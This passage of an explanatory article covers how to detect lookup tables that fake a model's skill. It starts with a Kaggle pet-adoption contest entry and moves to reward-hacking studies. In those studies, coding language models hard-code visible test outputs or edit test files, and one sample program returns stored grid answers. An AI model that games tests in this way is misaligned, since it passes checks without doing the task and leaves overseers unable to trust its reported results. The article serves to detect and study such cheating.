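A tester without access to the code could have edited the listings and run the program again. The right edit depends on the lookup table's key, which an outsider would not know. The table below covers two hypothetical keys, each with 85% of pets looked up, and, for comparison, a model with no lookup table. It assumes that such a model would not use a pet's record number.

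| Edit | Key is the pet's record number | Key is the exact listing text | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record number, same listing | Score falls to about 0.43 | No change | No change |
| One word of the listing replaced by a synonym | About 85% of predictions cannot change | Score falls to about 0.43 | Little change |
| Age changed from 3 months to 10 years, same text | About 85% of predictions cannot change | About 85% of predictions cannot change | Many predictions change |
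| New pets | Scores about 0.43 | Scores about 0.43 | Scores about the same as on the test |

When an edit breaks the match, the genuine model takes over and makes a plausible prediction for every pet, whereas a pure table would fail completely. The tester would see a score of about 0.43 and might conclude that the model was merely fragile.

Individual predictions would help to distinguish the two. Suppose the program looks up 85 of 100 pets, and its genuine model is right for 60% of pets. The program gets 85 pets right from the table and 9 of the other 15 from the model, for a total of 94. After an edit that breaks every match but does not affect the model, it gets 60 right. All 34 predictions that change from right to wrong belong to looked-up pets, and no prediction changes from wrong to right.

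A fragile model would normally show changes in both directions, as the language models did when testers paraphrased questions or shuffled answer options. A change in only one direction is therefore evidence of stored answers. The edit would probably affect the genuine model slightly too, so the tester should expect a few changes in the other direction among the 15 pets that the program did not look up.

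The age edit works differently because it leaves the match intact. A learned model's prediction should change when a kitten becomes a ten-year-old cat, although the tester cannot score the new prediction because nobody knows how quickly the altered pet would have found a home. But if 85% of the predictions stayed exactly the same after every such change to age, breed and fee, they would have to be coming from something other than the listing. These unchanged predictions are the closest equivalent here to an old-answer error.

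Testing the program on new pets would have given the clearest result without any knowledge of the key. Pets listed after the contest have no stored answers, so the program would have scored about 0.43 on a large batch of them. A lower score could also mean that the market for pets had changed, but the other leading entries could serve as a control. If they kept their scores while BestPetting lost more than half of its own, a changed market could not explain the difference.

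All these tests are much weaker when the table is small. If the program really had looked up only one pet in ten, breaking every match would have lowered its score from 0.485 to 0.428. A drop of that size is easy to mistake for ordinary fragility, and the one-way pattern would rest on only a few pets in every hundred.

Reading a program's code reveals a small lookup table as reliably as a large one. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require contestants to publish their solutions. The rules already required an open-source licence, but this did not require anyone to make the code public.

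### Programs that hard-code test outputs

Language models that write code can produce the same kind of table when they can see the tests their program has to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues ways coding agents exploit their tests, calls this visible-test overfitting. One form is code that checks for a sample input and returns the expected output.

Deng and colleagues measured how this behaviour develops during training. They used 950 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and included a few example tests in each prompt. A program earned full reward if it passed either all the hidden tests, typically dozens of cases, or a weaker check that it could satisfy by hard-coding the examples. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, ten times each, for up to 400 steps per run.

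Some programs passed only the visible examples. At first, most of these were ordinary incorrect attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding eventually dominated the training, probably because a program that contains the expected outputs passes the examples every time, while an incorrect attempt passes them only by luck.

One of the submitted programs should take the numbers of rows and columns in a grid and return the number of ways to colour it with three colours so that neighbouring cells always differ. The program stores the correct answers for three sizes (3 for a 1 × 1 grid, 6 for a 1 × 2 grid and 580,986 for a 5 × 5 grid) and returns 0 for every other size.

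Rewording the problem would reveal nothing about this program, because it never reads the problem text. The tester has to change the program's inputs:

- Turning the 1 × 2 grid on its side gives a 2 × 1 grid, which still has 6 colourings. The program returns 0.
- Adding a cell to the 1 × 2 grid gives a 1 × 3 grid, which has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 colourings. The program again returns 0.

The first edit preserves the answer and the second changes it. Both expose the table, because it matches inputs exactly and returns a constant for any input it doesn't contain. If it instead fell back on a program that worked for small grids, neither edit would expose it, just as a good enough genuine model would have protected BestPetting's entry from detection.

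Another program from the same experiment fails on new inputs even though it isn't a table. It computes its answer from the input, but its formula is wrong. The task is to find the fewest copy and paste operations that turn one letter on a screen into n letters, where each copy takes everything on the screen. The program returns 0 for n = 1 and otherwise returns n. This is correct for every prime number and also for 4, so a tester who changed 3 to 5 would see a correct answer. It first fails at n = 6, which takes only five operations: copy and paste once to get two letters, then copy once and paste twice.

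Failures on fresh inputs therefore do not all come from stored answers, which complicates the results of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of longer software projects. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure how far an agent has worked towards the tests instead of the user's goal. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Some of that gap may come from programs written in good faith whose features work separately but interfere with one another, and weaker models would make more of those mistakes too.

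In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with a direct reading of the code as ways to detect cheating. They gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where the agents could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, then checked the detection methods against human review. A language model that judged the submitted work was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added very little.
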